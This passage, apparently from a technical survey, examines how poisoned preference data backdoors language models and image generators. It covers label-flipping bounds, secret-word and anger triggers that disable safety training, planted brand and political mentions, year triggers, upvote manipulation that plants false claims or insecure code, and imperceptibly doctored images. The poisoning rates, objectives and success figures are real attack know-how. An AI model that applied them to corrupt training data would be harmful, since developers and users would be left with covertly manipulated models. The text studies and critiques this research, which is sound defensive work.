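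Yang and colleagues offer two approximate methods. One repeatedly picks the pair whose shift is closest in direction to the part of −g still to be covered. The other searches a lattice, a regular grid of points built from the shifts, for a point close to −g, and penalizes extra flips. The lattice method is better suited to finding the smallest set but becomes slow as the number of pairs grows.

They also prove a minimum. If no feature list is longer than 1, a single flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β, so an exact attack needs at least this many flips:

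flips ≥ length of g / (2β)

The attack in the example needs fewer flips when the penalty is weaker (a smaller β). Reaching 98% glasses takes ten flips when β is 0.1 and 48 when β is 1. Each flip moves the gradient less when β is smaller, and Yang and colleagues note that cancelling a fixed g may therefore take more flips, but g also changes with β.

A related result can rule out attacks. Yang and colleagues calculate the farthest that any K flips could shift the gradient. If g is longer than that, no choice of K labels will produce the target. The limit is lower when the pairs push in many different directions, because their shifts then add up to less. A dataset may still be safe even if g is within the limit.

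Their experiment used pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, with features from a small frozen language model. They took 50 pairs, flipped seven at random, and computed the target that those flips would produce. Both methods recovered the same seven flips. The greedy method took about a seventh of a millisecond, and the lattice method took 0.7 seconds. After retraining, the distance between the clean and the attacked generator was 0.224. In related runs, the distance between generators trained on the recovered flips and on the original flips was about 0.012.

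The setup guaranteed that a solution existed, and the target was the result of seven random flips rather than a behavior an attacker would want. Those seven flips were also 14% of the 50 labels. The 0.012 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it hardly changed even when a method picked the wrong flips. The experiment shows that the search works on a small problem, but it does not measure harm, because the generator only chose between fixed answers instead of writing text.

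### How many flips are really necessary?

Kusaka and colleagues start from an already planned attack and look for one that has the same effect but flips fewer labels. If the features are fixed, the labels affect a linear reward model only through the sum of the feature differences (winner minus loser), so two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same model. For example, an attacker who flips 15 pairs toward glasses and five away from them makes ten more flips than necessary, because flipping ten toward glasses would give the same 60-to-40 result.

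In a large dataset the waste is less obvious, since the effects of many different pairs can partly cancel. Kusaka and colleagues make the search manageable by letting labels change by fractions. This turns it into a convex optimization problem, which standard software can solve:

minimize the total label change, while keeping the sum of feature differences the same and every label between 0 and 1

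A fractional label has a practical meaning if several people judge the same pair. If four out of five prefer the first image, the pair's label is 0.8. With one judge per pair, the attacker has to round any fractional label to a whole flip or no flip, which may change the result slightly.

They also derive limits on the cost. Write the planned label changes as a list c, and let p be the part of c that affects the reward model, which they obtain by projecting c onto the patterns that the features can register. Then:

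minimum cost ≥ (sum of the squares of p) / (largest entry of p, ignoring sign)

For ten flips among the 100 glasses pairs, p spreads the change evenly, with 0.1 on each pair. The sum of squares is 1 and the largest entry is 0.1, so at least ten flips are needed. The upper bound never exceeds the number of flips in the original plan, and it can be much lower when p is small compared with c.

An attacker can change fewer labels when there are far more pairs than features, because many sets of labels then have the same effect and the attacker can choose the one that requires the fewest changes. In simulations, this reduction appeared once there were about five times as many pairs as features. Kusaka and colleagues also prove that adding features to a fixed set of pairs never reduces the number of changes an exact attack needs, because fewer sets of labels then have the same effect.

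The theorem compares fixed feature sets, whereas a neural reward model can change its features during training. The theorem therefore need not conflict with the Amazon experiment by Wu and colleagues, where the linear reward model resisted attack better than the neural one. Kusaka and colleagues show that in the worst case, the ability to change features makes an attack easier, although they consider that case too pessimistic for real training.

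The researchers tested the method on language models by planning a RankPoison attack that flipped 5% of the labels, then removing as many flips as they could. They trained every part of the models with DPO, although the theory behind removing flips assumes fixed features. The middle columns show the average increase in answer length over a model trained on clean labels.

| Dataset and model | Full attack | Reduced attack | Flips saved |
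|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 40% | 13.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29% | 29% | 10.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 25% | 37% | 8.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 27% | 30.4% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 108% | 87% | 29.8% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 163% | 127% | 20.0% |

The reduction was larger on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 pairs, than on this version of PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907. A third dataset, with only 3,820 pairs, showed no reduction, as the theory predicts when features outnumber pairs.

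On HH-RLHF, removing 30% of the flips halved the increase in response length for Phi-3.5-mini. Even the largest reduction left about 3.5% of the dataset's labels flipped, or some 5,600. The method moderately reduces the number of flips an existing attack needs, but these results give no evidence that a few dozen flips would make a model verbose in general.

### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

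An attacker who can't change existing labels may still be able to add new pairs. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, ask how many pairs the attacker would need. In the glasses example, it would take 25, since 75 wins against 50 losses is again 60%. Flipping labels would take only ten, because each flip adds a vote for glasses and removes one against. With 1,000 evenly split pairs, the attacker would need 250 added pairs or 100 flips.

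Nika and colleagues prove more general bounds. For RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the original model, and for tasks in which the generator gives a single answer to each prompt, it is enough to add this many pairs, rounded up:

(λ × W² + 2 × n × W) / 0.278

Here n is the number of existing pairs, W is the length of the weight vector that makes the attacker's target optimal, and λ is the strength of a separate penalty on large reward weights. The constant 0.278 is the maximum of x / (1 + e^x), which limits how much one added pair can contribute. The bound grows in proportion to n, so the more clean data there is, the more pairs the attacker must add to guarantee success. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, the bound also grows with the number of possible prompts and answers, which makes it of little use for text.

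For DPO they prove a lower bound. Apart from rounding, the attacker must add at least:

(λ / 0.278) × (D − tolerance)² − n

D is the distance between the original generator's weights and the target's, the tolerance is how far the result may be from the target, and λ is now a penalty on changing the generator's weights. The paper also proves an upper bound for DPO, which rises with n like the bound for RLHF.

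Nika and colleagues combine the two results and conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative to RLHF, the farther the target lies from the original generator. This makes sense because the penalty on movement rises with the square of the distance. However, the lower bound subtracts n, the number of existing pairs. If λ is 1, D is 10 and the tolerance is negligible, the first term is about 360, so with more than 360 existing pairs the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison needs a distant target or a small dataset, and they expect targets to be distant in practice. But common preference datasets contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, so the target would have to be very distant, which makes the theorem a weak reason to prefer DPO for security.

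The attack in the proofs would also be hard to carry out. The attacker must be able to write two answers with any desired difference in features, and must add many copies of that same pair. A simple check for duplicates would find the copies, so a real attacker would have to vary the pairs and might need more of them.

### What the theorems assume

All three theoretical studies give the attacker a great deal of knowledge, and their main results apply to models with fixed features.

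| Study | What the attacker changes | Model in the main theorems | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Existing labels | DPO with a log-linear generator | The features and the dataset |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Existing labels, by fractions | Linear reward model, trained to its exact optimum | The labelled dataset and the form of the reward model |
| Nika and colleagues | Added pairs only | Linear rewards, and log-linear generators for DPO and penalized RLHF | The dataset, the original generator and the training method |

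Yang and colleagues explain why this attack is less reliable when the generator is a neural network. Flipping a label still shifts the gradient by an amount the attacker can calculate exactly, but that amount changes with the weights. The loss may also have several low points, so cancelling the gradient at the target no longer guarantees that training will end there. If there is a separate reward model, the error in its scores must also carry through reinforcement learning to affect the generator.

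The evidence for neural networks comes from experiments. The language models in the experiments described here had at most 13 billion parameters, and in nearly all of these experiments the attacker could choose from the entire dataset. A group of annotators who see only a few thousand pairs would have fewer useful labels to flip, but none of these studies measured how much that would weaken an attack on a language model.

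## What do planted preference pairs do to language models?

Planted preference pairs can teach a language model to mention a brand, to praise or attack a named organization, or to drop its safety training when a prompt contains a trigger. In several experiments, planting 1% to 5% of the training data was enough, but similar shares barely affected some other models. Reward models often learn a planted preference from far less data than it takes to change the language model.

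Unlike label flipping, planting preference pairs can promote something that no existing answer mentions. For example, an attacker can write an answer in which an old fisherman wears a particular brand of glasses, and mark it as chosen over an ordinary one.

The attacker can also write the prompt, which makes triggers possible. If an odd word appears only in the attacker's pairs, no other pair shows the model how to respond to it.

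Many experiments combine the two methods. Researchers add a trigger to an existing prompt and swap the labels on its answers, so the attacker writes part of the prompt but none of the answers.

### A word that turns off safety training

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers a dishonest annotator who writes harmful requests, ends each one with a secret word, and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. Rando and Tramèr simulated this on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF by adding the word to some prompts and swapping their labels. The table gives the share of test pairs in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the human-preferred answer higher.

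| Share of pairs poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Planting 212 conversations, or 0.5% of the data, was enough to make the reward model favor the wrong answer more often than not. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall.

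The chatbots were much harder to corrupt than the reward models. Rando and Tramèr trained chatbots of 7 and 13 billion parameters against the poisoned reward models, using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The trigger started to work only when they had poisoned about 5% of the pairs, ten times the share that corrupted the reward model. The chatbot's size made no difference.

The effect weakens at this step because the attacker no longer controls the answers. The chatbot writes them and the reward model scores them, so a harmful answer earns a reward only if the chatbot happens to write one after a prompt with the trigger. When only 0.5% of the prompts contain the trigger, there are few opportunities for this to happen. Poisoning more pairs creates more opportunities and also strengthens the reward model's wrong preference.

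Poisoning 3% of the preference pairs was enough if the researchers ran PPO for two passes over the data instead of one, or if they poisoned only conversations about a single harmful topic. The single-topic attack had little effect on other topics.

All of this assumes the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning. If the developer used a separate set of prompts, the trigger would probably never appear at that stage.

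### Praise and blame for named organizations

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) wrote the answers in the planted pairs and used no trigger. They picked six targets, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, and tried to make a language model mention each one favorably or unfavorably. They tested both sentiments for each target on two datasets, for a total of 24 attacks.

The researchers had PaLM 2 rewrite good answers to mention the target. In the largest group of planted pairs, the rewritten answer is labeled as preferred over an answer that people had rejected. In the rest, either an answer that mentions the target with the wanted sentiment is preferred over one with the opposite sentiment, or a rejected answer that doesn't mention the target is preferred over one with the unwanted sentiment. The researchers added 3,500 pairs to Stanford Human Preferences (1% of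 its size) and 2,000 to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (4.6%). They also added planted answers to the examples for supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training.

Poisoning left the reward models' accuracy on ordinary pairs unchanged at about 72%. But the poisoned models scored planted answers above the answers people had originally chosen 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset and the sentiment. Clean models did so 14% to 31% of the time on HH-RLHF. On Stanford Human Preferences they did so 62% to 67% of the time, so some of the effect there probably came from PaLM 2's writing style rather than the poisoning.

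Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained the generator on the winners of best-of-n selection among 32 answers to each prompt. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded, meaning that the mentions the attacker wanted were increasing and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. Ten of the 12 favorable attacks reached 95% or more. Unfavorable mentions were harder to produce, and five of the unfavorable attacks ended at 3% or less.

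A small effect can grow this much because the poisoned reward model selects from many answers. Every attack succeeded when more than 5.3% of the generator's answers already contained the wanted mention after supervised fine-tuning. At that rate, a set of 32 answers has an 82% chance of including at least one with the mention, and the reward model will usually pick it. At 0.1%, the chance would be 3%.

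When a clean reward model ranked the same answers, it rarely picked one with a mention until most of the answers contained them. So the attack depended on both the poisoned examples, which made the generator produce some mentions, and the poisoned reward model, which then selected them.

Without a trigger, however, a successful attack is easy to notice. Some of the chatbots mentioned their target in nearly every answer, even when it had nothing to do with the question.

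### The same attacks on 22 models

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO and kept the supervised fine-tuning data clean. Each attack used the same trigger, a short everyday sentence at the end of the prompt.

One type of attack, content injection, is meant to make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The researchers had a language model insert the target term into the chosen answers in 3% of HH-RLHF. The other type, alignment deterioration, is meant to make answers less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions. UltraFeedback rates these four qualities separately, and the researchers changed 5% of it so that the chosen answer was worse than the rejected one on the target quality. Each type had four targets, which made eight scenarios.

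| Model family | Parameters, in billions | Average rise in mentions, in points | Average loss of quality, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 / 1.5 / 3 / 7 / 14 / 32 | 8 / 29 / 16 / 31 / 78 / 54 | 16 / 23 / 27 / 28 / 31 / 33 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4 / 14 | 37 / 82 | 24 / 29 |
| Llama-2 | 7 / 13 | 67 / 12 | 20 / 24 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 / 9 | 11 / 9 | 20 / 25 |
| OLMo | 1 / 7 | 10 / 15 | 13 / 17 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 / 9 | 2 / 0.7 | 24 / 27 |

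Both columns compare answers to prompts with the trigger against those of a clean model. A separate reward model measured the loss of quality.

Fu and colleagues conclude that size does not reliably protect a model, and the mixed results in the mentions column support this. In the quality column, the larger model lost more in every family, though it may have had more quality to lose. The losses also varied widely across the four qualities. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, and honesty by at most 12.

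When the trigger was absent, most models behaved within two points of their clean versions.

A model can be unsafe even if its mentions of one name rise only slightly. Llama-2-7b mentioned Tesla only 4 points more often, but Trump 96 points more often. The choice of trigger mattered just as much. Across eight triggers, the rise in Llama-3-8b's mentions of Tesla ranged from 5 to 97 points, and phrases that looked out of place tended to work best.

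Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share, r, between 0.01% and 5%, and found that the frequency of mentions roughly followed this rule:

log(frequency) = a × r + b

For Tesla and Llama-3-8b, a is 143.4 and b is −7.41, which gives these frequencies:

| Share of pairs poisoned | Predicted share of answers that mention Tesla |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
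| 5% | 79% |

Under the rule, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four. They take this as evidence that even a tiny amount of poison can change a model dramatically, but the rule implies nearly the opposite for small amounts, because quadrupling a frequency near zero leaves it near zero. The rule must also break down at some point. For Trump mentions by the same model, where the fit was worse, it predicts a frequency of 189% at a poisoned share of 3%.

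In another experiment, every prompt stated the current year. Fu and colleagues poisoned the pairs dated 2024 and 2025 and left those dated 2022 and 2023 clean. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was 28 and 32 for 2026 and 2027, which were not in the training data, and stayed at 63 for 2020 and 2021. So the model had learned something like "2024 or later", and a developer who searched for the exact trigger would miss part of the behavior. The researchers call this a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training but differently in use. That seems too strong, because they trained the bad behavior directly and the model only had to extend a pattern of dates.

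### Is DPO easier to poison?

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report that corrupting 0.5% of the data is enough to poison DPO, compared with at least 4% for PPO. They used the same harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr and also combined a trigger with swapped labels.

The two figures come from different ways of choosing pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues reached 0.5% by first training a model on clean data with DPO. They then used it to calculate the implied score difference z for every pair and poisoned the pairs with the largest z. Flipping a label adds z to the loss, so flipping these pairs most contradicts what the model learned from the clean data. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2 7B's answers to prompts with the trigger were after five passes over the data.

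| Share of pairs poisoned | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning a selected 0.5% of the pairs did about as much as poisoning a random 4%. With random pairs, DPO needed about 4% to 5%, roughly what Rando and Tramèr needed with a reward model. The headline comparison therefore overstates the difference between DPO and training with a reward model.

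DPO may still be weaker against a careful attacker. Rando and Tramèr also tried poisoning the pairs with the largest score differences, and for their reward model this worked about as well as poisoning random pairs. Training time complicates the comparison. They ran PPO for a single pass in most experiments, and after two passes of DPO, poisoning the selected 0.5% of pairs had raised the harmfulness rating only to 2.09, compared with 1.99 for random pairs.

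To select the pairs, the attacker also needs the whole dataset and a clean version of the victim model, because the best pairs differ between models. Among the top 0.5% of pairs, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had 22% in common, and Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either.

Pathmanathan and colleagues needed far more data for attacks without a trigger. Even with selected pairs, they had to flip 25% of the labels to get the effect of flipping a random 50%. In *Best-of-Venom*, 1% to 5% was enough without a trigger. The likely reason for the difference is that few honest pairs have anything to do with Pfizer, while the whole harmlessness dataset is about harm, so nearly every honest pair in it counteracts the attack.

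### Anger as a trigger

An attacker who plants a secret word usually has to type it to get the effect. Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) wanted a trigger that ordinary users would set off themselves, so in *GREAT* they chose violent requests that come with an angry remark, in any wording.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 write about 5,000 angry sentences on different topics and in different styles, and set some aside for testing. They grouped the training sentences by similarity and took the most central sentence from each group. They then added these sentences to the poisoned prompts and swapped the labels. For comparison, they tried a fixed rare word and randomly chosen angry sentences. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer when a violent request included an angry sentence that the model had not seen in training.

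| Sentences in the poisoned prompts | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rare word | 48% | 51% |
| Random angry sentences | 62% | 63% |
| Central angry sentences | 72% | 86% |

The baseline model in the top row had never learned to connect anger with harmful answers, but it still gave them about half the time. So the angry sentences account for about 24 of the 72 points at 1%. This was also a weakly protected model, and every poisoned version in the table gave harmful answers to at least 23% of normal prompts.

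Dutta and colleagues also ran the attack with a reward model and PPO. For Gemma-2B, success on unseen sentences fell from 62% with DPO to 57% with PPO when 1% of the data was poisoned, and from 76% to 69% when 10% was. The extra stage weakened the attack only slightly, whereas in Rando and Tramèr's experiments it raised the share of poisoned data needed tenfold. One reason may be that this attack covers only violent requests, since Rando and Tramèr also found that a narrow attack needs less data. The training settings may also have helped the attack, because Dutta and colleagues tuned them on the rare-word attack.

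### Upvotes for false claims

Chatbot users can't write the answers they vote on, but they can prompt the chatbot to write what they want. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user ask the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvote the false one and downvote the true one. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, produced the false statement 68% of the time, which gave the user many chances to upvote it.

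Most of their experiments trained Zephyr with KTO, a method that learns from single upvotes and downvotes instead of pairs. They mixed 200 malicious votes with 1,800 ordinary ones and then asked questions with two possible answers:

| Planted content | Wrong choice before | Wrong choice after |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal is real | 5% | 65% |
| A false piece of financial news | 34% | 81% |

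The figure for the animal comes from the stronger version of the attack, in which the user also adds the question other people are likely to ask.

With the false news, the number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. When 100 malicious votes were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked the false answer 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary votes barely counteract the attack because they concern other subjects. If so, millions of honest users would not protect a chatbot on a subject that few of them ask about. *PoisonBench* can't show whether number matters more than share, because it kept the dataset size fixed and the two rose together.

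The planted claims rarely appeared when the model wrote freely. When asked an open question about the animal or the news, it gave its original answers, even when 40% of 5,000 votes were malicious. In a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious votes out of 10,000, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, because with just 200 malicious votes, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its programs. It could already write that code with or without the check, so the votes only had to make leaving it out more likely.

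The attack was also much weaker with DPO, where the model chose the planted claim about 11% of the time and wrote it in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable to those of KTO, but their figures don't support that. They tested only small open models, and a commercial developer may filter votes before training on them. A single user therefore poses a real danger for some kinds of behavior, such as coding habits, but these results are weak evidence that one person could plant a fact in a major chatbot.

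### Learning a preference without writing it

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) reports an even wider gap between choosing an answer and writing one. It studies poisoned datasets that also raise a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use them. With supervised fine-tuning, poisoning 2% to 10% of the examples produced the attacker's behavior on 82% to 100% of new prompts that contained the trigger.

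They then tried DPO on HH-RLHF with 10% of the pairs poisoned, using the topic of AI as the trigger. In each poisoned pair, the chosen answer was negative about AI, and the rejected answer gave similar information without the negative stance.

| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs where the chosen answer is more probable, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
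| New prompts about AI that get a negative answer, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

Wu, Hong and colleagues suggest that the cause is DPO's loss, which depends only on how the two answers in a pair compare. Suppose a generator names a certain brand of glasses in 1% of its answers, gives the rejected kind of answer 9% of the time, and writes something else 90% of the time. Training could raise the brand to 2% and cut the rejected kind to 0.5%. The brand is now four times as likely as the rejected kind, and with β at 0.1 the loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.53, even though the generator still names the brand in only 2% of its answers.

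That can't be the whole explanation, because other DPO attacks worked well with less poison. The models' starting point probably matters too. Both models had gone through clean fine-tuning and almost never criticized AI unprompted, whereas in *GREAT* the fine-tuning data was also poisoned and the models already gave harmful answers fairly often. The training of these two models was also light, with one pass that adjusted only a small set of added weights, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning grows stronger with more passes.

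The 7% result, which comes from a single run with one model and one target, is also within the range that *PoisonBench* found. *PoisonBench* kept its fine-tuning data clean as well, and with 3% of the preference pairs poisoned, its version of Qwen-2.5-7b mentioned Starbucks 78 percentage points more often but Trump only 2 points more often.

A simpler possibility is that the models memorized the training pairs without learning a general preference for criticism of AI. The experiment can't rule this out because it measured their preferences on pairs from the training data but their writing on new prompts. Measuring their preferences on new pairs would help to settle the question. If they still favored the negative answers, the preference would be general but would not carry over well from ranking answers to writing them.

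## How can preference data push an image generator toward chosen attributes?

In two recent experiments, researchers shaped preference data to control what an image or video generator produces. Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of a preference dataset so that certain prompts would produce an attribute nobody had asked for. In 21 of their 24 tests, the attribute appeared in more than half of the images. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, labeled millions of pairs so that an image of a man always beat one of a woman, or the reverse. The share of men in a video generator's output went from 90% to 98% when the labels favored men, and to 65% when they favored women.

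### Pairs that the attacker labels

Each version of Duan and colleagues' BadReward attack links an everyday phrase to an attribute that the prompt doesn't mention, for example "old people" to eyeglasses. Users will type such phrases and trigger the planted behavior without knowing it.

In the label-controlled form, the attacker writes a prompt that contains the phrase and generates two images for it, one with the attribute and one without. The attacker marks the first as chosen and adds the pair to the dataset. Both images fit the prompt, so the pair does not look wrong on its own. The reward model learns to score images with glasses higher when the prompt mentions old people, and little in the other pairs trains it to favor glasses for other prompts.

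Duan and colleagues tested how many planted pairs the attack needs by varying the pairs' share of the data from 0.5% to 2.5%, with fruit as the trigger and strawberries as the target. At 2%, the reward model scored the image with strawberries higher in nearly every test pair. They used 2% from then on, about 900 pairs in a dataset of 44,900.

### Honest labels on doctored images

The clean-label form exploits how developers build many reward models. They take an existing image encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and freeze it (leave its weights unchanged). They then train only a small network on top, which receives the features but not the pixels. If someone can change an image's features without visibly changing the image, the reward model in effect judges a different picture from the one the annotators see.

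For a prompt about an old man, the attacker prepares three images: a target image in which he wears glasses, a good base image without glasses, and a worse image without glasses. The attacker then alters the base image slightly to solve this problem:

minimize ‖g(x) − g(target)‖², while no pixel of x differs from the base image by more than a small fixed amount

Here x is the doctored image and g is the frozen encoder. The solution still looks like the base image, but its features are close to those of the man with glasses. The attacker submits the doctored image with the worse one, and annotators honestly choose the better picture.

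The reward model then trains on a pair in which the chosen image's features mean roughly "old man with glasses" and the rejected image's features mean "poor picture of an old man". These features differ in both quality and the presence of glasses. Thousands of clean pairs already train the reward model to favor quality, so the poisoned pairs mainly add a preference for glasses.

DPO has no reward model, so the attacker targets the generator's encoder. Generators like Stable Diffusion work on a compressed code for each image, which a decoder turns into pixels. If the doctored image's code is close to the code for a man with glasses, DPO pushes the generator toward glasses much as if the attacker had supplied an actual picture of a man with glasses.

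Duan and colleagues found that doctored images could shift a reward model's scores further than openly labeled pairs. The attacker needs to know the encoder, but that may not be much of an obstacle when developers build on public ones such as CLIP.

*DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) describes a later attack that is hidden in the same way but uses a different calculation. It targets vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. One goal was to make a model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden while still recognizing Biden. The attacker adds pairs in which the answer marked as better really is better, and changes only the images, too slightly for people to see.

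Yang, Xu and Lai's attacker, described earlier, picks labels whose effects on the DPO gradient add up to the desired change. Jian and Yang leave the labels alone and adjust the images until the gradient points the right way:

maximize the cosine similarity between the gradient from the poisoned pairs and the gradient that would bring about the attacker's goal

With 2% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 98% of the time on unaltered photographs, without a trigger. The attacker needs the model's exact starting weights, which are public for open-weight models. The attacked models produce text, so the result is not direct evidence about image generators. But some developers use vision-language models to judge images, and a poisoned judge could mislabel the preference data used to train the next generator.

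### What the generators drew

Duan and colleagues attacked two image generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with clean-label pairs. They trained each generator with a version of DPO for image generators and, separately, with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, the generator makes several images for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the images that beat the group's average more likely. Three vision-language models then checked each new image for the target, which counted as present if at least two of them found it.

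| Prompt mentions → target | SDXL: before / DPO / GRPO | SD 3.5: before / DPO / GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accident → blood | 3% / 52% / 61% | 5% / 41% / 93% |
| Attractive lady → black skin | 2% / 88% / 52% | 2% / 88% / 68% |
| CEO → bald | 5% / 54% / 63% | 9% / 92% / 65% |
| Fruit → strawberry | 9% / 79% / 86% | 6% / 97% / 90% |
| Cat → anime style | 4% / 83% / 53% | 0% / 16% / 2% |
| Old → eyeglasses | 27% / 97% / 84% | 8% / 92% / 88% |

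For "attractive lady", the share of SDXL's images that showed a woman with black skin rose from 2.34% to 87.50% with DPO and to 52.38% with GRPO. The odds rose about 290-fold and 46-fold, respectively.

These effects are large compared with those in the language-model experiments, where a generator sometimes learned to rank the planted answer higher but rarely wrote it. They also varied widely, with the target appearing in anywhere from 2% to 93% of images after GRPO, even though the poisoned reward models favored it in at least 88% of test pairs for every goal. Testing the reward model alone would not have shown which attacks would work.

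The table has one "before" figure per generator, not one per training method, so these figures seem to describe the generators before any preference training. The same generators trained on clean preferences would be a better control. That training probably would not have raised the figures much, though, because reward models trained on clean data favored the target in only 8% to 56% of test pairs. For "attractive lady", they chose the image with black skin 44% and 35% of the time, so they leaned against the attacker's target even without poisoning.

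On 1,920 ordinary prompts, the poisoned generators did about as well as before, with their average PickScore changing by at most 0.5%. On prompts with a trigger, the average fell by 6.3% for SDXL and 5.3% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, drops that Duan and colleagues describe as moderate.

The percentages make the drop look smaller than it is. SDXL's average fell by 1.44 points, from 22.81 to 21.37. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that difference means people would prefer the original generator's image about 81% of the time. A developer could therefore notice the problem by comparing the two versions on prompts about CEOs or old people, but would have to think of testing those prompts separately.

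### The cats that stayed realistic

Duan and colleagues' attack failed almost completely at one goal, which was to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in anime style. The model did so in 1.95% of images after GRPO and 15.62% after DPO. The poisoned reward models favored the anime cat in 91% and 88% of test pairs, so they were not the problem. SDXL also learned the behavior easily.

The likely cause is that Stable Diffusion 3.5 hardly ever draws such cats. GRPO works only with images that the generator produces itself. For each image in a group, it calculates:

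advantage = (image's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The groups in this experiment had four images. If one image shows the target and scores slightly higher than the other three, which tie, its advantage is 1.7 no matter how small the difference, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. So even a slight preference in the reward model can produce a strong push toward the target. But if none of the four images shows the target, the group provides no push toward it.

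Before poisoning, the generator produced black skin in 1.56% of images for "attractive lady". At that rate, about 6% of groups contain an example, which was evidently enough to push the generator toward that attribute. The generator produced no anime cats in 256 attempts before poisoning.

That count is weaker evidence than it seems, since a generator with a true rate of 1% would draw none in 256 attempts about 8% of the time. Better evidence comes from the examples that Duan and colleagues show, in which Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew realistic cats even when the prompt asked for a flat anime style. The generators that made the poisoned pairs drew flat anime cats easily.

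DPO does not need the generator to produce an example, because the preference pair supplies one. This may be why DPO did somewhat better. DPO still cannot easily teach a style that the generator can barely produce.

Duan and colleagues offer this only as a plausible explanation. They could test it by first teaching Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw anime cats from clean data and then repeating the attack. The explanation agrees with *Best-of-Venom*, where every attack succeeded if the language model already mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its answers. An attacker will therefore find it easiest to exaggerate something a generator already does occasionally, and demographic attributes nearly always fit that description.

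### Would annotators notice?

The clean-label attack depends on honest people choosing the doctored image, so Duan and colleagues checked whether they would. They showed 120 clean-label pairs, 20 for each goal, to three annotators who did not know which images were doctored. They did the same with 120 pairs in which the better image openly showed the target. The annotators picked the better image in each pair and flagged anything that looked abnormal.

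| | Doctored image | Image that openly shows the target |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators preferred it to the worse image | 91.67% | 70.83% |
| Annotators flagged it | 0.83% | 0% |

Only one pair in 120 was flagged, though individual annotators flagged as many as 7.5%. Duan and colleagues call the evidence direct but limited, which is fair for a study with three annotators per pair. Professional reviewers with image-analysis tools might also do better than people looking at a screen.

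The right-hand column shows that people chose the image with the target 71% of the time even without doctoring, because the alternative was worse. An attacker who knows nothing about encoders could therefore submit good pictures of old people with glasses alongside poor pictures without them, and most honest voters would choose the pictures the attacker wants. By the earlier arithmetic, a win rate of 71% gives a bonus of about 0.9 points if the pairs differ in nothing else. These pairs also differ in quality, so part of that bonus may go to quality instead. Someone could also spot the pattern by looking at many pairs together, whereas the doctored images show no glasses at all.

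Methods that deal with disputed labels would probably not help much against doctored images. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), for example, finds that minority preferences in image data harm the trained generator, and proposes a modified form of DPO as a remedy. But most people agree with the labels on doctored images, so those labels are not minority preferences.

### Is it stronger than poisoning the pictures?

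An attacker can also target supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the generator learns directly from captioned images. Duan and colleagues compared BadReward with two attacks on this stage.

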